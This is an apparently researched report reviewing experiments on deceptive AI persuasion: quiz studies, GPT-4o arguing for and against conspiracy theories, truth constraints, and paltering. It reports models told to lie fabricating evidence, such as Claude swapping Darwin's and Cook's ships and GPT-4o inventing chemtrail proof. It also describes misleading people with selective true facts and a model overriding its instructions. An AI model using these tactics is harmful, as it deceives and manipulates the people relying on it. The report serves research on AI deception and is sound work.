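Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less effective when they were logically invalid (p = 0.02). One invalid explanation cited a nationwide bus tour as evidence that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", but the tour wouldn't show this. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them from deceptive AI.

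This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares only four false headlines that had a valid deceptive explanation with seven that did not. The seven include a claim that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which people may have rejected because it was absurd, however good the argument for it. Valid arguments are also presumably harder to generate for absurd claims, which would make it hard to separate the effects of validity and plausibility in so small a set.

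The researchers also looked for traits that protect people from being misled. Scores on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question their first intuitive answer, made no detectable difference. People who trusted AI more were more influenced by wrong verdicts given without an explanation, but trust didn't increase the additional effect of an explanation. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident. That result (p = 0.02) came from one of many such tests, so it could easily be chance.

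Danry and colleagues found that explanations made deception more effective for news headlines, but not detectably for trivia. In the trivia experiment, reported in the 2024 version of the paper, another 610 people rated statements. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised their belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, more than it did for headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little invested in trivia, so a verdict is enough to change their minds, but that they want reasons when the subject is news.

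### An earlier result of "just as convincing"

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found no advantage for deception in their first experiment on this question, reported in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (2022). They had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading a GPT-3 explanation. They scored each judgment from 0% to 100% by how close it was to the truth, so a change in score shows whether people moved toward the truth or away from it.

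Honest explanations raised the average score on true headlines from 53.1% to 83.9%, and on false headlines from 62.7% to 79.3%. Deceptive explanations lowered the score on true headlines to 41.7% and on false headlines to 25.8%. Averaged across both kinds of headline, honest explanations raised scores by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered them by about the same amount.

That symmetry is partly a coincidence of averaging. Explanations that called a headline true moved people by 31 points when they were honest and 37 when they were deceptive. Explanations that called a headline false moved people by only 17 points when honest and 11 when deceptive. In this sample, whether an explanation called a headline true or false mattered more than whether it was correct, so a different mix of true and false headlines would have changed the overall result. The pattern could have come from the particular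 headlines chosen, since there were only 14, and it does not appear in the 2025 experiment.

Some people in the 2022 experiment were also told that the explanations came from a human fact-checker, and others that they came from an AI. The stated source made no significant difference to their scores or to how much they trusted it.

### A quiz with money at stake

In both headline experiments, people had little reason to care whether they were right and couldn't ask the AI questions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) changed both conditions. The team first released the study in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and the figures here are from a later revision.

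The first experiment had 1,242 American participants, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 tried to persuade quiz takers by live chat. The researchers randomly assigned 354 quiz takers to a human persuader, 354 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 to take the quiz alone. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won a bonus of £10, twice the basic payment.

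For each question, the persuader had an equal chance of being assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Each pair had two to three minutes per question, and each side sent at least two messages.

The questions came from three sets of 18. The trivia set had true-or-false statements, some with a trick in them. The "illusion" set paired a real option with one that was usually invented, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. The third set asked for forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher in two weeks, so participants couldn't look up the answers.

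Claude's instructions described the task as a game that the quiz taker had agreed to play. They allowed it to lie and told it to pretend, if asked, that it was arguing for the right answer. When told to convince someone that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*, Claude said that Darwin had sailed on HMS *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's, swapping the two men's ships. It also claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

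Claude was allowed to lie whichever answer it argued for, so "truthful persuasion" in this study means arguing for the right answer, and Claude could have invented evidence for it. The same is true of a newer experiment of this type in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where the prompt allowed the AI to lie and told it that the correctness of its answer was unimportant. Neither experiment shows how persuasive an AI would be if it had to argue honestly.

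### Who gained more, the truthful or the deceptive persuader?

Liu and colleagues measured how often quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for. The paper's term for this is "compliance", and in this report it is the "agreement rate".

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human persuaders | 85.1% | 35.4% |

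Truthful persuaders seem to win easily here partly because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without any help. Those people all count as successes for a persuader arguing for the right answer, while one arguing for the wrong answer starts with only the people who would have got the question wrong. A fair comparison measures how far each persuader raised agreement above what it would have been anyway.

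Suppose that p is the percentage of questions people get right alone. Without persuasion, they would agree with the right answer p% of the time and with the wrong answer (100 − p)% of the time. Claude's gains are then:

- arguing for the right answer: 88.6 − p
- arguing for the wrong answer: 45.7 − (100 − p) = p − 54.3

If p is the score people get on their own, truthful and deceptive persuasion have equal gains when 88.6 − p = p − 54.3, or when p is about 71.5. Truthful persuasion gained more if p is lower than that, and deceptive persuasion did if p is higher.

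The solo group got 70.2% right, very close to the break-even point. With that baseline, the truthful gain is 18.4 points and the deceptive gain is 15.9, so truthful persuasion was slightly stronger.

By the paper's own comparison of accuracy, however, deception had the slightly larger effect. Quiz takers got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer, 12.2 points better than the solo group, and 55.1% right when it argued for the wrong one, 15.1 points worse.

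The two calculations give different results because of the forecasting questions. To measure agreement, the researchers treated the trend over the previous two weeks as the right answer, since nobody knew the real one yet. To measure accuracy, they waited two weeks and used what had happened. Four of the 18 trends didn't hold, so someone who followed a "truthful" Claude on one of those questions counts as agreeing but got the answer wrong.

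So 70.2% isn't quite the right value of p for the agreement rates. If solo quiz takers matched the trend just 1.3 points more often than they matched the outcome, the deceptive gain would be larger there too.

The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they use the same answers for everyone, but they still depend on which questions are included:

| Persuader and questions | Solo accuracy | Effect of arguing for the right answer | Effect of arguing for the wrong answer |
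|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all questions | 70.2% | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Claude, without forecasts | about 80% | about +14 | about −19 |
| Claude, without the 12 easiest questions | about 60% | +15.3 | −10.9 |
| Paid humans, all questions | 70.2% | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3, second experiment | 75.3% | +8.3 | −17.5 |

(The solo scores marked "about" are estimates from the paper's other figures.)

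Deception had a larger effect than truthful persuasion on questions people answered well alone, and a smaller effect on those they answered badly. Twelve questions were so easy that more than 90% of solo quiz takers got them right. On one of these, about Neil Armstrong, Claude could hardly improve anyone's answer but could in principle talk people out of a correct one. Dropping these 12 questions, a check the team had planned in advance, reverses the result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that solo accuracy of about 70% may have favored deceptive persuasion, and suggest that future quizzes aim for 50%.

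Even on the full set, the 2.9-point difference between Claude's two effects could easily be due to chance. The solo group had only 180 people, and a rough calculation from the reported spreads gives a standard error of about 3 points. The quiz is therefore good evidence that Claude could mislead people about as effectively as it could help them, but it doesn't establish that deception works better.

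### AI against paid humans

Comparing Claude with the human persuaders doesn't require a solo baseline, because both faced the same questions. Claude did better by 3.5 points when arguing for the right answer and by 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong one.

This doesn't show that AI is especially good at deception, because agreement of 85% leaves little room for improvement. The study also set aside the easiest questions and compared odds, which are less distorted near the ends of a percentage scale. Claude's advantage over a human was about the same in both directions, multiplying the odds of agreement by 1.54 when it argued for the right answer and by 1.64 when it argued for the wrong one.

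The human persuaders were ordinary survey participants whose messages totaled 14 words per question on average, compared with Claude's 70. They had a financial incentive to persuade but weren't necessarily skilled at it. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI also outperforms expert persuaders, so a lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain Claude's advantage.

### A second model

In the second experiment, 374 people took the quiz with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, and 185 took it alone. The researchers replaced the forecasts with six questions about personal finance and twelve about conspiracies. Half of the conspiracy claims were true, such as the claim that the CIA secretly tested LSD, and half were false, such as the claim that the Apollo landings were staged.

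DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong answer and raised it by only 8.3 when it argued for the right one. This is the study's strongest result for deception. But the solo group scored 75.3%, which again left less room for truthful persuasion to raise accuracy. The two effects would have been equal if the solo group had scored 70.7%, halfway between the scores after truthful and deceptive persuasion. Its score was nearly 5 points higher, which accounts for the gap of about 9 points between the effects.

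The result is still real, because people often start out knowing the right answer, and a deceptive AI can then lower their accuracy more than a truthful one can raise it. But the same AI could look better at truthful persuasion on a harder quiz.

The researchers also compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions that both experiments shared. DeepSeek and the humans were about equally good at arguing for the right answer (91.9% and 89.7% agreement, a difference that could be chance), but DeepSeek was better at arguing for the wrong one (34.7% compared with 28.2%). This comparison is less reliable than the one between Claude and humans because the groups come from separate experiments.

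### The effect of repeated lies

The quiz takers talked to the same persuader ten times, and the AI's deception became less effective over those conversations. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, agreement fell by about 1.6 points with each question. When it argued for the right answer, agreement fell by about 0.45 points per question, which could have been due to chance. DeepSeek's results were similar, while human persuaders were about as effective at the end as at the start.

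Claude's deception may have been slightly more persuasive than its truthful answers on the first of the ten questions and clearly less persuasive by the last. If the declines followed a straight line, agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell from about 53% to 39%, and agreement with its right answers fell from about 91% to 87%. Using the same 70.2% baseline, Claude's deceptive gain fell from about 23 points to 9, and its truthful gain from about 20 to 16. The forecasting questions make these figures approximate, but the fall in the deceptive gain is much too large for that to explain it.

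Liu and colleagues think people learned to distrust the AI after noticing that it was arguing for a wrong answer. Nobody saw the correct answers until the end of the study, so quiz takers could notice this only on questions they already knew enough about. After people had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. For DeepSeek, it fell from 67.0% to 57.4%.

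People who catch an AI being wrong probably know more than others, so they might have agreed with it less often later anyway. But the same would be true of people who caught a human persuader, and their agreement barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after). That makes it more likely that quiz takers lost confidence in the AI, although the researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

It isn't clear why people were more forgiving of humans. Around nine in ten of those paired with an AI guessed correctly that it was one, but about half of those paired with a human also thought they were talking to an AI. Agreement with wrong answers didn't decline significantly in that half either, which suggests that believing the partner is an AI isn't the cause, though the comparison was small. Another possibility is that the AIs' repetitive style made their persuasion easier to notice. A later Claude model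 counted repetitive turns of phrase in the chats and found 5.3 per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans.

### Sounding certain

Claude also sounded surer of itself than the human persuaders did. It used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", and more maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely". When the researchers considered five features of style together, only the rate of maximizers helped to explain Claude's advantage over humans. But DeepSeek used maximizers even more often and was less persuasive than Claude, so a confident tone can't fully explain the advantage. The analysis also counted words without regard to context, and maximizers may go along with some other, unmeasured feature.

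Talking to Claude made quiz takers more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Claude's confident tone may have contributed to their confidence, which averaged 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for people who took the quiz alone. Because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, its partners' accuracy averaged around 69% across the questions where it argued for the right answer and those where it argued for the wrong one, slightly below the solo group's 70.2%.

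## Which side wins when the same AI argues for and against a conspiracy theory?

In 2024, Costello and colleagues expected a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories because it could draw on wide knowledge and tailor its arguments to each person, but both abilities can also support a false conclusion. A chatbot that can find facts that count against a Kennedy assassination plot can also find suspicious details that suggest one, and tailor those too.

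There was also some reason to expect debunking to do better, since belief in 2024 had fallen furthest for the least plausible theories. A chatbot arguing for such a theory should have little evidence to cite unless it can make some up.

In the bunking experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the same AI argued both for and against conspiracy theories. The team released three experiments in January 2026, then revised and retitled the paper in July and added a fourth with newer models. In total, 3,996 Americans took part.

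### Finding people who could go either way

Participants read a definition of a conspiracy theory with some examples, then described one they were "GENUINELY UNSURE" about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it. An LLM checked whether they sounded uncertain, and anyone who didn't could try once more. The LLM had instructions to let borderline cases through, including loosely related subjects such as the paranormal, so the requirement that first ratings fall between 25 and 75 was the stricter filter.

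The survey then randomly assigned each person, with equal chances, to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, so the two groups were similar, including in their starting beliefs.

The conversations could also be longer than in 2024. People could send up to ten messages and could stop after two.

Recruiting undecided people makes the comparison fair, but it might also make lying easier. Many of the 2024 participants knew their theory in detail. Someone who is unsure about a theory has probably read less about it, and so is less likely to notice when the AI invents a document or witness. The two sides might not be equally persuasive to people who know the subject well.

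### The averages were almost the same

The chatbot in the first experiment was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards largely removed, supplied by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its instructions were to engage with the person's own theory, be as persuasive as possible and stay on its assigned side, and it was allowed to lie on either side. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

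The second experiment gave the same instructions to the standard GPT-4o that any developer could use. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

Bunking was slightly ahead in the first experiment and debunking in the second, but both gaps are probably noise. In the team's third experiment, which had the same design, the 95% confidence intervals extended about 2 points either side of each average, so a gap of 1 or 1.5 points between averages could easily arise by chance.

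The averages also take account of where people started. A person at 70 has more room to fall than to rise, so a chance difference in starting ratings could favor one side. The researchers therefore fitted a model of this form:

movement = a + b × side + c × (start − average start) + d × side × (start − average start)

Here "movement" is the change in a person's rating in the direction the chatbot argued, and "side" is 1 for bunking and 0 for debunking. The last two terms account for the person's starting rating and allow its effect to differ between the two sides. So b is the difference in movement between bunking and debunking for someone who started at the average rating.

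The near-tie held across the subjects people chose, including the Kennedy assassination, 9/11, COVID-19 and election fraud. But in all three GPT-4o experiments, debunking did worse relative to bunking among people who already endorsed many conspiracy theories. Political ideology made a difference only in the first experiment, and trust in AI made no consistent difference. These analyses were exploratory, but the pattern among people who endorsed many conspiracy theories is more believable than most subgroup results because it appeared all three times.

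### What a control group could have changed

There was no control group, so nobody knows how much these undecided people's ratings would have moved without the AI conversations. A small drift would matter little in most persuasion experiments, but it matters more here because it makes one side look more persuasive and the other less.

If ratings would have fallen by 1.4 points without any persuasion, as they did in the control group of the second *Just the facts* experiment, some of the fall after debunking would have happened anyway. Bunking would have had to offset that 1.4-point drop before it could raise belief.

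| Experiment | Bunking, as measured | Debunking, as measured | Bunking, allowing for drift | Debunking, allowing for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (safeguards removed) | 13.6 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 10.7 |
| Second (standard GPT-4o) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 11.5 |

Bunking would then be ahead in both experiments, by 4.3 points in the first, while an upward drift of the same size would put debunking ahead in both. A drift changes the gap by twice its size, so one too small to notice in an ordinary debunking study could change which side comes out ahead here.

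It is hard to guess which way these people would have drifted. Regression to the mean lowered believers' ratings in earlier control groups, but people with middling ratings could drift either way. Some are usually sceptical, happened to answer 30, and would drift down, while others are usually believers, happened to answer 70, and would drift up. The net drift may well be close to zero, but "about equal" is as precise as the evidence allows. A third group chatting about cats and dogs would have settled the matter at fairly low cost.

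Politeness is less of a problem for this comparison because the chatbot's aim was obvious in both groups. People who wanted to please it would have moved in whichever direction it pushed, which could inflate both averages but is unlikely to make one side win.

### Newer models, and whether they will argue the case

The tie might be specific to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The fourth experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, with their normal safeguards and with permission to lie. The July paper reports no consistent advantage for the truth across the models it tested, which could raise average belief in a conspiracy theory substantially, as well as lower it.

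An AI can only mislead someone if it is willing to try. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues write this as a product:

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(AI persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively)

Most experiments in this field measure how persuasive a model is when it agrees to argue, but safeguards mostly affect how often it agrees. If a model that raises belief by 12 points refuses half the time, and its refusals don't change beliefs, the average effect drops to 6 points even though its arguments are as persuasive as before.

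GPT-4o's safeguards did almost nothing to stop it from trying to persuade people of conspiracy theories, which is why the second experiment's results look so much like the first's. This was normal for the time. In a test by FAR.AI, a separate LLM judges whether a model's reply attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics. They tried less often on clearly harmful topics, but even the model that tried least did so in about a quarter of cases. When FAR.AI repeated the test on models released over the following months, OpenAI's and Anthropic's had improved and Google's had got worse.

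The newer models in the bunking experiments also differed, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refusing to argue for conspiracy theories. But a user who wants a bunking chatbot can pick a different model, so one company's safeguards mainly protect people who use its model.

### Debunking produced more big changes of mind

About 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a difference the averages don't show.

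If the averages were about equal, people who moved by less than 40 points must have moved less, on average, in the debunking conversations than in the bunking ones. For example, if both averages were 12.5 points, the 16% of the debunking group who moved by at least 40 points would account for at least 6.4 of those points (0.16 × 40). The other 84% would then have moved by at most about 7 points on average. In the bunking group, the 7% who moved that much would account for between 2.8 points, if each moved by exactly 40, and 5.3 points, if each moved by 75, the most the slider allows. The other 93% would then have moved by roughly 8 to 10 points on average.

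Debunking and bunking moved beliefs by about the same amount on average, but debunking changed more people's minds outright. It persuaded a minority very thoroughly and did less for the rest, while bunking moved more people by a moderate amount. Someone whose belief rises from 50 to 60 is still unsure, but someone whose belief falls from 55 to 15 has more or less dropped the theory.

People's starting ratings could account for part of this. Only someone who starts at 40 or above can fall by 40 points, and only someone who starts at 60 or below can rise by 40. If starting ratings were spread evenly between 25 and 75, 70% of people would have had room for each. But it seems plausible that more people leaned towards the theory, since they had picked it, and in that case more of them had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise. Still, the starting ratings would have to be quite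 lopsided to produce a ratio of more than two to one by themselves.

The other possible explanation is that true evidence is more likely than invented evidence to settle a question. For some theories, a single fact removes the main reason for believing, as when the 2024 chatbot explained that steel weakens long before it melts. A claim that a secret memo exists makes a plot seem more likely, but a careful reader would still want to see the memo. This is a guess. The researchers suggest only that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of belief, and they say this needs more research.

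One in 14 undecided people (7%) moved 40 points or more towards a conspiracy theory during a single chat, and the fact-checking system had rated nearly all of these theories false.

### People preferred the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy

After the conversation, participants said the bunking chatbot made stronger arguments than the debunking one, told them more that they hadn't heard before, and was more collaborative. They rated the two as about equally biased, even though the bunking chatbot's claims had scored lower for accuracy in the automated fact-check.

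The survey also asked people before and after the conversation how much they agreed with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT". Trust rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. The results with standard GPT-4o replicated those with the version without safeguards.

Novelty may be part of the reason. A fabricated witness is always new information, whereas most people who have wondered about the Moon landings have come across some of the standard rebuttals. Agreeing with participants may also have helped the bunking chatbot, since each of them had chosen a theory that they found at least half-believable.

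These ratings suggest that we can't count on people to punish an AI for misleading them. The people in Liu and colleagues' quiz seem to have grown wary of Claude because they sometimes knew the right answer. The bunking participants had one conversation, on a subject they had chosen and didn't know the answer to. If people can't tell that an AI is misleading them, how much they trust it doesn't show whether it is doing so.

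It is unclear whether the extra trust would make people easier to persuade next time. Trust in AI went with larger changes of belief in *Just the facts* but not consistently here, and no one tried to persuade these participants a second time. Participants also answered the trust question before the researchers revealed the deception, and their trust probably fell once they learned what the chatbot had been doing.

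### The correction went past the starting point

The researchers tried to correct the false beliefs and measured the effect. People in the bunking group first read a warning that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and had to answer questions to show they understood it. Then they talked with a second chatbot, which had the first chatbot's instructions and the full transcript of the first conversation. Its job was to identify the false claims and correct each one in detail, without judging the person for having listened. Finally, people rated the theory a third time.

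In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points after the chatbot argued for it ("bunking"), then fell by 19.2 points after the correction, leaving people between 5 and 6 points below where they had started. The same altered GPT-4o that had made the false claims corrected them a few minutes later under new instructions, and it was able to find the errors in its own argument.

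The correction worked well, but slightly less well than it first appears. People who heard only the debunking chatbot finished 12.1 points below their starting belief, while people who heard arguments for the theory and then the correction finished less than 6 points below theirs. The two groups started out alike, so by this comparison the corrected people believed the theory about 6.5 points more than they would have after debunking alone.

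Some of that gap may be a lasting effect of the false argument. Some may come from differences in the correction conversation, which focused on what the first chatbot had got wrong rather than on the person's original reasons, and which people could end after one message. The data can't separate these explanations because no group had the correction without the bunking.

It's also unclear which part of the correction changed people's beliefs, because they read the screen, passed the comprehension questions and had the second chat before they gave their third rating. Learning that the researchers had set out to mislead them might have been enough to make many people believe the theory less, whatever the second chatbot wrote. They would also have known which answer the researchers now hoped for, so politeness is more likely to have affected this rating than the first two.

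Someone misled outside a study would rarely get a comparable correction. A fact-checker doesn't usually have a transcript of the conversation that misled a reader, and wouldn't know which of its claims the reader had found convincing. The experiment is better evidence that a thorough correction can undo beliefs formed this way than that these beliefs will be undone in practice.

### What people would post

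The two sides differed most clearly in a task where people wrote a mock social media post. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while bunking had little effect on them, even though it could raise belief ratings by about 12 points.

In Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*, David Rand, a co-author of the bunking study, described several years of research on why people share false claims. What people share and like online seems to depend much more on partisanship and identity than on truth, but their answers look quite different when researchers ask them how accurate a claim is. This makes a gap between belief and sharing less surprising, since a change in what people believe may not carry over to what they post.

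That account explains why ratings and posts can diverge, but it doesn't predict the direction. Rand was describing people whose sharing is less accurate than their beliefs. The bunking conversations had the opposite result, since people's beliefs became less accurate and their posts mostly didn't.

The risk to a person's reputation might explain the asymmetry. Posting that the government staged an attack invites ridicule, and someone whose belief has risen from 50 to 62 may not feel sure enough to do it, whereas posting a doubt about the theory carries little risk. Large changes of mind could also matter. Debunking produced more than twice as many very large shifts as bunking, so it would change posts more if people mostly write a different post only once they have taken a firm view.

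A less interesting possibility is that undecided people tend to write posts that already repeat the theory's main claims, perhaps with a "who knows?" at the end, so debunking could improve the posts much more than bunking could worsen them. Comparing these posts with those of undecided people who had only chatted about cats and dogs would help test this, as would checking whether bunking changes the posts of people who start out as sceptics.

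Nobody published these posts, so participants had no real audience. On an actual platform, friends who already believe the theory might reward a post that promotes it, and the reluctance that seems to have held people back could disappear. But people might also be more reluctant to promote the theory under their own name than in a survey.

If the result does hold on real platforms, it limits the spread of AI-made conspiracy beliefs by people whom a chatbot has persuaded. But someone who wants a false theory to circulate can still have the chatbot write the posts, without persuading anyone first.

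## Does keeping to the truth cost an AI persuasive force?

GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories about equally when it had permission to lie. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced that permission with a truth constraint, an instruction that the model "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Under this constraint, 818 new participants had the same kind of conversation with the standard GPT-4o.

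Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking lost more than half of its effect.

| | Safeguards removed, could lie | Standard, could lie | Standard, told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief when arguing against the theory | 12.1 points | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Rise in belief when arguing for it | 13.6 points | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Veracity score, arguing against | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
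| Veracity score, arguing for | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| False claims, arguing against | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| False claims, arguing for | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The veracity scores come from another LLM with web access, which rated each checkable claim from 0 (false) to 100 (accurate). Claims that scored below 40 count as false. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims when the researchers asked it to be accurate, so it could evidently identify its dubious claims fairly well.

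### Debunking lost little or nothing

Debunking was 1.9 points weaker with the truth constraint than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals puts the constraint's true effect between a 5-point loss and a 1-point gain. Costello and colleagues call the debunking effects "statistically equivalent", which is a bit strong for a range that wide.

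The constraint also could not change much here, because standard GPT-4o was already mostly accurate when debunking. The version without safeguards is a better test of whether lying helps a debunker, because its share of false claims was more than twice as high. It was no better at debunking than the more accurate versions.

These comparisons are weaker than comparisons within one experiment, because the researchers recruited different participants each time. Participants averaged 48 years old in the third experiment and 59 in the first two. This probably matters little, because age didn't reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. The third experiment repeated the preregistered design of the second, but the researchers didn't preregister it separately, and they label all of its results exploratory. The difference between bunking and debunking within the third experiment is more reliable,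 because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

### Why bunking got weaker

In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed, whereas it followed instructions to debunk 99.5% of the time. The researchers read 60 conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory and found that it often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, about as much as ordinary debunking.

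In the remaining 85.2%, GPT-4o did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the standard model's effect. That is about 7.6 points if the standard effect is 11.9. Combining the two groups gives:

0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

This is close to the 4.6 points the researchers measured, so the two causes explain the result well. If GPT-4o had always argued for the theory, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points instead of 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4 of the 7 points that bunking lost, and switching sides for the other 3. By this estimate the weaker arguments mattered slightly more, although Costello and colleagues attribute the loss "largely" to GPT-4o switching sides.

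The theories that GPT-4o kept arguing for may also have been easier to support with true statements, so the 64% may be too optimistic for conspiracy theories in general. For a fairer comparison, the researchers identified the debunking conversations about theories that GPT-4o would have agreed to promote. In this comparison, debunking was still ahead of bunking by 3.1 points, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1. The truth constraint therefore fairly clearly favors accurate beliefs overall, but it is much less clear that true arguments win by a useful margin once the AI is willing to argue for the false side.

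### True statements, false conclusion

An AI that makes almost no false claims can still raise belief in a false theory. Costello and colleagues think it does this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It can pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side so that they imply something untrue.

In the second experiment, for example, one participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour. The standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, gave them fabricated evidence, and their confidence rose to 99%.

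A chatbot limited to the truth could have told the same person that the US Army sprayed zinc cadmium sulfide over St. Louis during the Cold War to study how a biological weapon would spread. It could also have said that several western states pay for cloud seeding, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Someone unsure about chemtrails might well find these facts alarming, but none of them is evidence that the white trails behind airliners are anything other than condensation.

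Checking these statements one by one would turn up nothing false, because the fact that would correct the impression isn't in the text.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, among others. The supplementary material includes a pro-Trump message that explained a proposed tax on the unrealized gains of households with more than $100 million, worked out the tax on a portfolio that grows from $50 million to $125 million in a year, and said that many people see such taxes as harmful and overly complicated. The fact-checking AI scored the message 95 out of 100. It also commented that the message gave a biased view of the proposal, but this barely affected the score, which was for accuracy.

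Another message conceded that Trump's "legal challenges" had cast a shadow over him, then praised his consistency. It scored 90, although the fact-checking AI noted that the message didn't specify his conviction. A pro-Harris message also left out relevant information. It cited a poll in which 46% of people thought a woman president would handle education better but omitted what the other 54% thought, and it scored 100.

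David Rand, who co-wrote both this study and the bunking one, said in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Costello and colleagues add that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may be hard for both human fact-checkers and AI deception detectors to catch.

The accuracy ratings offer some evidence that GPT-4o didn't need false claims to promote a theory. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of its bunking conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all of them. But in the third experiment, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points. If the truth constraint had removed only false claims, these two groups should have been about equally persuasive.

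GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation in both experiments, so length doesn't explain the difference. It may have added context, or stopped exaggerating how much the facts supported the theory. The instruction asked for "logical accuracy" as well as true statements, so following it would also have meant avoiding some paltering. Some of the 5.1 may also reflect conversations in which GPT-4o switched sides. Nobody assigned conversations to be more or less accurate, so any of these explanations could be right.

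### GPT-5.2 argued for the other side

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as if it were required to be truthful, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote people's conspiracy theories, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It openly declined in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Among the people it was supposed to convince, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average.

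A model that declines a request to deceive people mostly leaves their beliefs unchanged, whereas GPT-5.2 often responded to such requests with an effective debunking. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false.

This protects people only if the model is right about which theories are false. A few of the participants' theories were probably true, and a model that argues against theories on its own judgement could talk people out of a true one. The behaviour also depends on each developer's choices. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 got the same instructions and promoted the theories in 88% to 97% of conversations.

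These three models also lied to very different extents, with no sign that more lying meant more persuasion:

| Model told to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Of the three models that mostly followed the researchers' instructions, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. Still, Claude made more than half of its case without claims that the fact-checking AI rated false, and it was at least as persuasive as the others.

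### More persuasive models were less accurate

Political opinions are a different test, because a chatbot can usually find true facts to support either side of a policy question. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 LLMs argued for positions on 707 British political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom are counted more than once in the headline figure of 76,977 participants. The researchers used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

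The AI's claims were mostly accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100. But most of the techniques that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

One technique was post-training, further training after a model has learned to predict text. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, a chatbot then generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

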